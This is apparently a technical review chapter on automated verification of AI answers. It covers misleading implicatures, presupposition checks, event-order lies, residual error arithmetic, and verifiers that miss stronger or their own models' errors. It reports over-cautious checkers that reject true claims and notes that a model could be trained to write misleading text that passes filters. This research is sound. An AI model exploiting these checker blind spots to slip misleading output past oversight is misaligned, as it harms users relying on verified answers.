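The checks described so far look for false statements, so they miss the error in answer E. The source supports both of the answer's sentences ("Migraine is common in pregnancy. Drug X reduced migraine days by 2 a month."), but together they suggest a treatment that nobody has tested in pregnant women. To catch this error, a verifier has to work out what readers will conclude from an answer and compare that with the source. Recent models seem to be good at guessing these conclusions but are much worse at deciding which to flag, and a verifier that flags every unsupported one will block many faithful answers.

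### How an answer implies more than it states

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners routinely understand more than a speaker says. They assume that the speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and informative enough, and they fill in whatever makes the remark fit that assumption. Grice called the result a conversational implicature. If someone complains that "some places" tax people heavily, listeners infer that not all places do, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". In answer E, readers assume that the sentence about pregnancy is relevant, and it would most obviously be relevant if Drug X helped with migraine in pregnancy.

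A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting anything. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) tests whether models notice this by following the remark about taxes with "i think they all do that now". Adding "Drug X has not been tested in pregnant women" to answer E would likewise remove the reassurance while leaving both original sentences in place. A verifier therefore has to process the whole answer to determine what it implies.

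A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, give an example from a set of test questions: "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" Anyone who replies with a year has accepted that she did. Suppose answer E also contained the sentence "The trial in pregnant women lasted 12 weeks." The length of the trial matches the source, so a quick check might pass the sentence despite its false assumption that pregnant women took part.

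Readers also tend to take the order of statements as the order of events, and often as cause and effect. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of John, who "had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her". If John had decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence would be true, but most readers would still misunderstand what happened. Answer E also changes the meaning through order. The source describes the trial before mentioning pregnancy, while answer E puts pregnancy first, which makes it the topic, so the trial result reads like a solution to the problem.

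People often understand "if" as "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. Nobody has tested Drug X in pregnant women, so the sentence "If a pregnant woman is over 35, nobody has tested Drug X in women like her" is true. But adding it to answer E would make the answer worse, because many readers would conclude that a trial had included younger pregnant women.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a news headline and photograph that presented an immigration operation as a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers, although the full article was largely about public concern that the operation was too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. Every short text omits something, but an omission is misleading when the missing fact would have stopped readers from drawing a false conclusion. Answer E doesn't mention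 that there was only one trial or that it lasted 12 weeks, but its misleading omission is the lack of testing in pregnancy.

### Why logical proof doesn't solve the problem

In some fact-checking systems, a language model translates a claim into a logical formula. A solver, which is a program that applies fixed rules of inference, then tests whether the formula follows from facts the system already accepts. If the translation is right, the solver never passes a claim that doesn't follow. Chan and colleagues argue that it will still pass misleading claims, because people don't draw the same inferences as a solver. Their main example has four steps:

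1. The system knows one fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent.
2. Someone asks it to check the claim that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10 percent.
3. In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so the solver passes the claim.
4. People who hear "A or B" take both to be possible. They conclude that other European countries might face higher tariffs, and the system has no evidence for that.

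Chan and colleagues worry that a checker will approve such sentences when somebody else writes them, not that it will write them itself. The same thing happens with "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", which follows from the known fact but leads readers to think the increase is uncertain. Answer E doesn't even need an unusual rule of logic, because the solver passes it when each of its two sentences is supported.

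Chan and colleagues answer three objections. One is that developers could add a second test, so that a claim has to be logically sound and also meet some other standard. They reply that this would reject reasonable claims, because many inferences that people rightly accept are not logically valid. For example, if a trusted source reports that the US central bank may raise interest rates by half a point, most people would accept that it may also decide not to, but a solver can't derive this. Rejecting a claim only when it fails both tests would let the misleading claims through. The reply is fair, but it is an argument against requiring logical soundness at all. A system that already requires soundness already rejects these reasonable claims, so the second test would add only its own false alarms.

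Another objection is that people who want to mislead prefer simple lies to careful compound sentences. Chan and colleagues answer that developers could train a language model to write whatever passes the filter. They don't cite a case of this, but they hardly need one, because a model can produce something like answer E by accident when it shortens a leaflet.

The last objection is that the system could show users the logical derivation and let them judge it. Chan and colleagues doubt that most users would read the derivation or be able to tell from it that a sentence is misleading. Users who asked a language model to check it for them would again be relying on a model to notice the problem.

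Even researchers who favour formal methods accept the main point. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems in *SoK*. They call the gap between soundness and misleadingness "a real boundary" on what these methods can deliver. They add that splitting a text into claims may lose what the text implied, even if it doesn't change what is true. Answer E loses its implication in this way when an extractor turns it into two claims.

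Kekatos and colleagues think the objection is weaker for claims about arithmetic. Their example is VeriFin, which checks financial claims against companies' filed figures. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. That is a strong result for incorrect figures, but a correct figure can still mislead in the wrong context, as the 2 in answer E does.

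### How advertising regulators decide what an advertisement implies

Advertising regulators have long dealt with true statements that together convey a false message. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks at the net impression an advertisement makes on its audience. According to its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the agency examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It described the same test in the Federal Register (2016).

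The FTC can identify a directly stated advertising claim from the statement alone. To identify an implied claim, it first considers the advertisement's whole text, which phrases appear next to each other, the kind of claim and the kind of sale. This is often enough. When it isn't, the FTC requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers take the advertisement to imply the claim. Under a separate FTC policy on evidence for advertising, advertisers need a reasonable basis for both stated and implied claims.

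Several of the rules fit answer E well. The FTC considers how an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as pregnant women, would be understood by a reasonable member of that group. If an advertisement has two reasonable interpretations and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Small print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

Under the policy, advertisers aren't responsible for every odd conclusion somebody might reach. The FTC quotes an earlier case, which says that selling Danish pastry baked in America isn't deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Leaving out useful information isn't automatically deceptive either. A misleading claim also has to be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC normally treats claims about health and safety as material.

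A verifier can't copy the FTC's procedure directly. The FTC considers one advertisement at a time, has people to interpret it and can ask for evidence about consumers. A verifier usually has a few seconds and no readers to ask. The FTC's limits on what counts as deception are still useful, because a model that lists everything readers might conclude will include many conclusions that few readers would draw, such as that Danish pastries are made in Denmark.

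### Recognizing what a passage implies

Entailment classifiers could help only if they recognized implications. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari et al., 2025) tests this with INLI, a dataset of 10,000 short passages and 40,000 statements about them. In one passage, Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie replies that she is too tired. "Sophie claims to be too tired" is an explicit entailment because it follows directly from what Sophie says. "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening" is an implied entailment because the reader has to work out that her reply means no.

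Havaldar and colleagues trained the same language model separately on four standard entailment datasets, then counted how often each version recognized the two kinds of statement.

| Training dataset | Implied entailments recognized | Explicit entailments recognized |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| WANLI | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| MNLI | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| ANLI | 71.4% | 98.3% |

The training data probably explains much of the gap. The team estimates that only 4 to 16 percent of the supported statements in the four datasets were implied, with the largest share in ANLI. Havaldar and colleagues describe a score near 50 percent as random guessing, but these classifiers choose among three labels. More likely, the classifiers had learned to treat anything a text doesn't state as neither supported nor contradicted.

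Training on INLI raised the score on implied entailments to 88.5 percent, on a slightly harder version of the task that also required telling implied statements from explicit ones. Human annotators agreed with the labels about 94 percent of the time. Larger models of the period, given only eight examples, did worse, with GPT-4o at 61 percent and Claude 3 Sonnet at 74 percent. A model trained on INLI's conversations scored 96.5 percent on other conversations but 69.5 percent on passages about social situations. INLI has no medical or legal section, and a model wrote most of its text.

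INLI tests only one of the three steps needed to catch a false implication in an answer. In INLI, the model is given a statement and has to judge whether the passage implies it. For answer E, the verifier has to generate the statement "Drug X is a suitable treatment in pregnancy" itself, judge that readers would infer it from the answer, and then find that the source doesn't support it.

Better recognition of implications could even cause misses if developers used it carelessly. Suppose a search step retrieves only the first two sentences of the Drug X source, which contain the same facts as answer E and suggest the same false conclusion. A classifier trained to accept implied entailments might then label answer D, "Expectant mothers can take Drug X without worry", as supported. A stricter classifier would be more likely to leave the claim open. A verifier should therefore check what an answer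 implies as well as what it states, but should not treat a claim as supported when the source merely suggests it.

### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test for stories that mislead through the order of events. In its introductory example, Mike was violent towards Amy, then she left him and went out with John. The false version contains the same events but puts the outing with John first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

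They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. The amount of shuffling depends on how many pairs of events are in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order / all pairs

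Five events form ten pairs. Swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair in the wrong order, so the shuffle degree is 0.1 and the lie is very hard to spot. Reversing all five gives a shuffle degree of 1. The test has four difficulty levels, from easy (0.80–0.90) to extreme (0.05–0.15).

The table shows how well several checks separated the true summaries from the false stories. The scores are AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100, so random guessing would score about 50.

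| Check | How it reads the text | Average | Extreme level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Separate facts | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| SummaC-Conv | Separate sentences | 55.85 | 55.68 |
| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.63 | 56.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.49 | 59.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore (the proposed repair) | Separate facts plus their order | 65.25 | 57.87 |

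FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, since it ignores the order of facts. GPT-4o-mini did better when given the whole text than when checking one fact at a time, but its score of 64.23 was still poor.

DoveScore separates events from descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks every item against the source. It then has a model sort the supported events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the text being checked, and compares the two lists. The final score is:

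score = event share × supported events × order score + description share × supported descriptions

The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree. Suppose a story has eight events and two descriptions, all supported by the source. If the shuffle degree is 0.6, the story's overall score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. A check that ignored order would give the same story 1.00.

Zheng and colleagues report that DoveScore gains over 8 points on AlignScore, the best of the older checks that split up the text. But it gains about one point over simply asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and does slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini on the extreme level. The repair also deals only with order. Answer E has one event and one description, both supported, so nothing can be in the wrong order and the answer would get full marks.

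The test may be harder than ordinary verification in some ways. The sources average about 4,200 words, so a model can fail because it loses track of a long plot. The shuffling is also random, whereas someone trying to mislead would choose an order that supported a particular false story. However, two annotators checked 200 of the false stories and found that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

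All the models in the test are old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026, which would very likely score higher. The problem has not gone away, though. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of 14 models read truthful posts and then, more than 65 percent of the time, accepted conclusions that none of those posts established. In the same study, acceptance stayed above 50 percent after a judge reviewed the posts.

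### Guessing the conclusion and naming the trick

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, included newer models in a study of 2,216 public messages that professional fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2025. One message compared poverty rates under two US presidents. The figures were accurate, but the message implied that Donald Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Joe Biden's had increased it. It left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that had affected the figures.

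Each model had to classify a message as not misleading or choose from six mechanisms by which it misled readers, such as omission, exaggeration and unsupported inference. Yi scored the results with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 over all seven categories | 0.383 | 0.520 |
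| Omission or selective presentation | 0.276 | 0.463 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.567 | 0.578 |
| Not misleading | 0.179 | 0.393 |
| Reader's likely conclusion fully matched | 91% | 97% |

The last row comes from a separate task, in which the models wrote what a typical reader would conclude from the message. They did this well but had trouble explaining how the message led to that conclusion.

The models received each message and some background, such as who wrote it and when, but not the fact-checkers' evidence, so their low scores don't show how a verifier with a source would perform. Recognizing an omission is difficult without knowing what is missing. The categories also overlap, but each message has only one main label. The poverty message, for example, both omits context and encourages an unsupported inference. Only 63 of the messages were not misleading, so the score for that category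 depends heavily on a few cases. Still, that score suggests that the models too readily labeled fair messages as misleading.

The high scores in the last row also call for some caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reference answers before people checked and corrected them. Claude Fable 5's 97 percent match is therefore partly agreement between two language models about what a reader would probably conclude. Yi did not ask a sample of ordinary readers what they had concluded. The results still make it plausible that a model shown answer E would write down "Drug X helps with migraine in pregnancy", the claim that extraction leaves out.

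### Checking a list of likely inferences

An obvious remedy is to have a model list the conclusions readers will probably draw and check them along with the stated claims. This is nearly the opposite of current practice, since some extraction prompts, such as the one from Oukelmoun and colleagues, forbid the model to interpret anything.

Chan and colleagues propose a version of this called claim expansion. A language model writes inferences that people are likely to draw from a claim, including ones that are not logically valid. A solver checks each inference, and the claim's score is the share it can verify. Chan and colleagues also argue against training these models to reason strictly by formal logic, because the models need to make the same leaps as human readers.

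The paper doesn't test the idea, and the scoring rule conflicts with the paper's reply to the first objection. Suppose the trusted source reports that interest rates may rise, and the answer repeats this exactly. A likely inference is that rates may not rise. Chan and colleagues consider that inference acceptable, but the solver can't derive it, so the faithful answer's score goes down. Because the score is an average, it can also hide one serious problem. If four harmless inferences pass and "Drug X is safe in pregnancy" fails, the score is still 0.80.

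The Drug X answers show how quickly false alarms can arise. For answer E, a model might list these inferences:

- Drug X helps with migraine in pregnancy.
- Drug X is safe to take during pregnancy.
- The trial included pregnant women.

For answer A, the faithful paraphrase "Drug X gave people about two fewer migraine days a month", it might list these:

- Drug X would help most people with migraine.
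- The benefit continues for as long as people take the drug.
- Drug X is safe for ordinary adults.

The source supports none of the six. A verifier that flags any answer with an unsupported inference would correctly flag E, but it would also flag A. It would probably flag almost any useful sentence about a drug.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this remedy. Their test pairs 1,000 news previews, each a headline and a photograph, with the full articles. Half of the previews mislead readers by leaving something out. The proposed method has a model write down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article, and then decide whether the two differ in an important way. The rates below are calculated from the published recall figures.

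| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning | 24% | 19% |
| 8B model trained on verdicts only | 25% | 7% |
| 8B model trained to compare interpretations | 12% | 16% |

Comparing interpretations cut the trained 8B model's miss rate from 25 to 12 percent but more than doubled its false alarms. That may be a good trade-off for a safety layer. Reasoning without special training was less useful. It reduced misses in the small model but added many false alarms, and in the large model it only added false alarms.

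These rates are probably better than a verifier would achieve in ordinary use. Li and colleagues had two language models label the previews by comparing interpretations, much as the proposed method does, and kept only the cases where both gave the same label. Human annotators agreed with more than 94 percent of the labels, but the selection removed the ambiguous previews, which are the most likely to cause problems.

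### When the checker rejects true assumptions

Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach on questions. A user's question may presuppose something false, and several systems try to keep the generator from answering as if it were true. In these systems, a model lists the question's presuppositions, checks each one and flags the false ones for the generator to correct. Developers usually evaluate such systems on sets with many false presuppositions, but Wang and colleagues also measured how they affect answers to ordinary questions.

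The researchers found that methods better at correcting false presuppositions were generally worse at answering ordinary questions. To find the cause, they skipped the listing step and gave the checkers presuppositions already known to be true or false. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study. A miss is a false presupposition that the model accepted, and a false alarm is a true one that it rejected.

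| Test | Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer questions | No documents | 7% | 67% |
| Cancer questions | No documents, with reasoning | 2% | 78% |
| Cancer questions | Web search | 4% | 69% |
| Questions built from a database of facts | No documents | 8% | 26% |
| Questions built from a database of facts | Web search | 6% | 24% |

MiniCheck, a small model made for checking claims against documents, did even worse on the cancer questions, rejecting nearly nine in ten true presuppositions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the checkers rather than the listing step. The checkers reject whatever they can't confirm, which often includes true claims.

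How much this matters depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13 percent of 100 questions from real ChatGPT conversations. Suppose 1,000 questions each contain one presupposition, and 130 of these presuppositions are false. At the web-search rates for the database questions, the checker would catch about 122 false presuppositions and reject about 206 true ones. At the rates for the cancer questions, it would catch about 125 false ones and reject about 600 true ones.

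To compare whole systems, they scored answers from 1 to 5 and weighted the averages by the same estimate:

overall score = 0.13 × score on questions with a false presupposition + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

By this measure, the best method was to have the model answer directly, without checking for presuppositions. Some services may still have reason to keep the check. The formula counts a needless correction and going along with a false belief as equally bad, but a medical service might accept several needless corrections to prevent one dangerous answer. False presuppositions may also be more common among patients than in general conversation. The 13 percent figure comes from only 100 questions, and all the models except Gemini were small.

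The study also did not test a list of inferences drawn from an answer. That task looks harder, if anything, because the wording of a question usually fixes its presuppositions, while readers can draw any number of conclusions from an answer. Each extra inference is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejected 24 percent of acceptable inferences and its errors were independent, it would flag 75 percent of faithful answers with five inferences each.

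A checker that looks only for support in the source is right to call a presupposition ungrounded when the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. But every answer relies on background knowledge that no leaflet states, such as the fact that a patient can count the days with a migraine, so a verifier that requires support for all of it would reject every answer.

A developer could shorten the list by using limits like the FTC's, having the model name only conclusions that a reasonable reader would draw and that would affect what the reader does. This would remove the item about Danish pastries, but it might not separate answer A from answer E, because "Drug X is safe for ordinary adults" is also a reasonable conclusion about health.

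The source's specific warning about pregnancy separates answers A and E. A verifier could therefore find the warnings and limits in the source, then check whether the answer discusses the same subject without mentioning them. It would flag Answer E, which discusses migraine in pregnancy but omits the lack of testing. Answer A doesn't mention pregnancy, so it would pass unless the user had asked about pregnancy. This check would need far fewer guesses about what readers think, but it would miss any false implication that the source doesn't warn about, and none of these studies tested it.

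A verifier could also clarify a flagged answer instead of blocking it. Li and colleagues had models rewrite misleading headlines using no more than three extra words. For answer E, the verifier could add the source's own sentence, "Drug X has not been tested in pregnant women", next to the trial result, where readers are more likely to see it than in small print. If the flag were a false alarm, the answer would only be one true sentence longer.

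## How a verifier's misses combine with the generator's errors

The share of bad answers that reach readers depends on both the generator's error rate and the verifier's error rates. Experiments since 2025 show that a verifier's error rates change with the generator, which makes this share harder to calculate. Verifiers tend to miss a larger share of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's, and many models are especially likely to accept their own errors.

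### The residual error rate

Let e be the share of answers that the generator gets wrong, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. The wrong answers that pass make up a share e × m of all answers, and the correct answers that pass make up (1 − e) × (1 − f). The share of passed answers that are wrong is therefore:

residual error rate = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose the generator's error rate e is 10 percent, the verifier's miss rate m is 30 percent and its false-alarm rate f is 10 percent (all invented figures). Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and 30 of those pass. Of the 900 correct answers, 810 pass. So 30 of the 840 answers that pass are wrong, or about 3.6 percent.

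The formula is easier to interpret as odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each correct one:

odds after checking = odds before checking × m / (1 − f)

In the example, the verifier multiplies the odds of an error by 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, reducing them from 1:9 to 1:27. The same verifier would leave a residual error rate of 0.7 percent with a generator that errs 2 percent of the time, and 25 percent with one that errs half the time.

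False alarms also raise the residual error rate, because they remove correct answers and leave the missed errors in place. If f rose from 10 to 40 percent in the example, 30 of the 570 passed answers would be wrong, or 5.3 percent. If m equals 1 − f, the verifier passes wrong and correct answers equally often, so it does not lower the error rate.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the fall in the error rate the "verifier gain". It is 6.4 percentage points in the first example. They prefer this measure to the verifier's accuracy, which doesn't show how much the verifier improves a particular generator's output.

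### Which errors remain

A verifier can miss some kinds of error more often than others, which a single miss rate doesn't show. In another invented example, 80 of 1,000 answers contain a stated error and 20 contain only an implied one, like answer E about Drug X. The verifier misses 10 percent of the stated errors and 90 percent of the implied ones, and has a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

| Type of answer | Before checking | Share passed | After checking |
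|---|---|---|---|
| Stated error | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Implied error | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Correct | 900 | 90% | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 83.6% | 836 |

Of the 836 answers that pass the verifier, 26 (3.1 percent) contain errors. Implied errors were 20 percent of all errors before checking, but they are 69 percent of those that remain. A reviewer who samples the passed answers and looks only for false statements would find errors in about 1 percent of them and miss the implied errors.

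Human review may not make up for a verifier's misses. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains of reasoning with planted errors, and both found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or inventions.

Better checking of stated errors soon stops helping much. Halving the miss rate for these errors to 5 percent would lower the residual error rate from 3.1 to 2.6 percent, and catching every one would lower it only to 2.2 percent. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) includes this kind of limit in its formula, as a separate term for errors that no checker in a given family can detect.

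The mix of errors also affects how much a better generator helps. Suppose a new generator makes 40 stated errors instead of 80 but still makes 20 implied ones. Its error rate falls from 10 to 6 percent. The verifier now passes 22 of 60 wrong answers, so its overall miss rate rises from 26 to 37 percent, though it is unchanged. The residual error rate falls only from 3.1 to 2.5 percent.

### Long answers

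Errors add up in long answers. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, each with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and the verifier deletes the wrong claims it catches but misses 30 percent of them. A given claim is then wrong and still in the answer 0.6 percent of the time. If errors and misses are independent:

share of answers with a wrong claim left = 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.30)²⁰ = 11.3 percent

The same invented rates give these results for other lengths:

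| Claims in the answer | At least one wrong claim before checking | At least one left after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 12 | 21.5% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 26.0% |

The average ChatGPT reply contains about twelve claims, by VeriScore's count. A verifier could miss only about 2.5 percent of wrong claims if no more than 1 percent of 20-claim answers were to keep one. Every free-text checker described so far misses far more.

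Errors are often not independent, since a generator that misreads a source may get several related claims wrong. Clustering doesn't change the average number of wrong claims left, 120 per 1,000 answers of 20 claims, but it puts them in fewer answers. If the remaining wrong claims always came in groups of three, they would appear in 40 answers instead of 113.

### Stronger generators' errors are harder to catch

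So far, the miss rate for each kind of error has been held constant. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) instead gives each individual error its own chance of passing. The verifier's overall miss rate is then an average over the errors a particular generator makes, so it can change when the generator does.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. It used GPT-4o and 14 open models, and had each of the 15 check answers from all of them. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each verifier received the question and a worked solution, but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

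Strong generators mostly fail on hard problems, which could make their errors look harder to catch than they are. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues compared miss rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32 percent of the errors from the weak generator Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This may be partly because the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects.

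Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves, get basic arithmetic wrong or stop before giving an answer. A strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. In 98,782 wrong solutions labelled by GPT-4.1-mini, surface errors such as contradictions and bad arithmetic became less common as generators got stronger. This fits the explanation, although the labels come from a model.

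To illustrate the practical effect, we can apply the formula to a weak generator that errs on 40 percent of questions and a strong one that errs on 10 percent, with a false alarm rate of 10 percent for both. These three figures are invented, but the miss rates are measured.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before checking | 40% | 10% |
| Miss rate | 32% | 83% |
| Residual error rate | 19.2% | 9.3% |

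The strong generator is still the better choice, even though the verifier halves the weak generator's error rate and barely changes the strong generator's. A developer who upgraded the generator and assumed the miss rate would stay at 32 percent would expect a residual error rate of 3.8 percent, less than half the actual rate.

More recent models show a similar but less regular pattern. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematics experts mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and each model then checked all three sets. All of them found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. GPT-5 was the strongest generator, but both GPT-5 and Gemini missed the largest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so a generator's strength alone doesn't determine how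 hard its errors are to catch.

In one case, Gemini made a general claim but proved it for only one value. A fairly strong open verifier passed the step without mentioning the gap. A similar error occurs in ordinary text when an answer generalizes a result from one trial of adults to everyone.

An older study, *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), tested nine automatic checks and found they generally did worse on summaries from the best models of the time than on those from earlier models. Detectors were only about 50 percent accurate on the newer summaries in *FaithBench* (2024), but those summaries are the disputed cases described earlier, so the figure doesn't show a further decline.

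### When a model checks its own answers

Many systems use the same model as generator and verifier. Lu and colleagues compared this self-checking with verification by a different model, using 37 open models and nine sets of questions. Self-checking brought the smallest gains, and a verifier from another model family usually brought the largest. Models that were better at answering questions were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When the verifier was a different model, its miss rate was higher the more its own solutions resembled the generator's.

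Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from self-checking because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from two older model families. If so, the mix of errors changes much as it did in the earlier example. The model has already removed the errors it can easily find, so the errors left for a second check by the same model are mostly ones it can't.

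A model could also accept its own errors because it accepts almost everything. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated these explanations using questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions. Each then judged every wrong answer from all six without being told which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. A statistical model adjusted for how readily each verifier accepted answers and how convincing each generator's errors were.

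The table gives the odds that the verifier accepts its own wrong answer, divided by the odds that it accepts another model's wrong answer. To illustrate this ratio, the last column gives a calculation that assumes the verifier accepts half of the other models' wrong answers.

| Verifier | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Own wrong answers accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
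| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

All six models favoured their own errors. They also tended to favour their own correct answers, so part of the effect is a general preference for their own output. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. But three models accounted for most of that difference, and MedGemma, which has the highest odds ratio, showed no clear difference.

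Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79 percent of cases the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Jin and colleagues did better with a method that tests one specific difference:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
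3. A separate run answers that question without seeing either answer.
4. Another run decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which was the original.

This lowered the average miss rate to 39.5 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for the best competing method. Balanced accuracy was still only 61.2 percent, not far above guessing. For answer B, a text version could have a model answer "By how many days a month did Drug X reduce migraine?" from the source alone. That might catch the confusion between 2 and 12, but Jin and colleagues tested the method only on images.

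### Errors that survive a self-check

A model can fail to correct an error because it doesn't recognize it, or because it continues from its own text without questioning it. To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The measure is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error from a user)

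On the easiest questions, such as "What letter comes after A?", Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error came from a user, but only 42.7 percent when it was in the model's own reply. That gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.427 / 0.997, or 57 percent. Across three sets of questions, 14 open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5 percent.

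This kind of failure is fairly easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89 percent, and models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the problem to training examples that rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it.

However, Tsui planted those errors, and the models could correct most of them when they came from a user. Models have much more trouble with the errors they make on their own. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made and presented them as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. On factual errors, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3 percent and Llama-3.1-8B corrected 10.8 percent. A verifier might do somewhat better, because it only has to flag an error, whereas Tsui's test required the right answer.

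Running the verifier as a separate step should therefore remove most of the blind spot that Tsui measured with planted errors, because the model then receives the answer as input. But the separate step doesn't give the model any knowledge or skill it lacked as a generator. The models in Jin and colleagues' experiment also judged answers in a fresh context, and they still accepted more of their own errors.

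Newer agents that can run commands and inspect the results still have this problem. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their work 99.5 percent of the time, and when a check indicated an error, it was right 92.7 percent of the time. But many wrong results passed, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they found. A failed check was therefore much stronger evidence of an error than a passed check was of correct work.

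### How far this carries over to text claims

Most of these results come from tasks where the verifier has to solve the problem again. Checking a claim against a source is different because the source contains the evidence. If a generator invents an arrest date, a verifier from the same model can check the source and find no such date, even if both would have given the same date from memory. For inventions like this, the own-error effect is probably smaller than in the medical image tests. Jin and colleagues also found that miss rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on ordinary ones, so their average of 71 percent is a poor estimate for other tasks.

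Lu and colleagues found that verification helped less on knowledge questions than in mathematics and logic, where a solution is often easier to check than to find. A verifier is weaker when it has no source to check against and relies on what the model remembers.

The results probably carry over best to errors of interpretation. A model may write answer E because it treats the trial result as relevant to pregnancy. If the same model then checks the answer, it receives the same three source sentences and may well make the same connection. None of these experiments measured how much more often a model accepts its own misreadings of a source, so the odds ratios are a reason to expect the effect in text, but not an estimate of its size.

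## Retrying until an answer passes, and adding more verifiers

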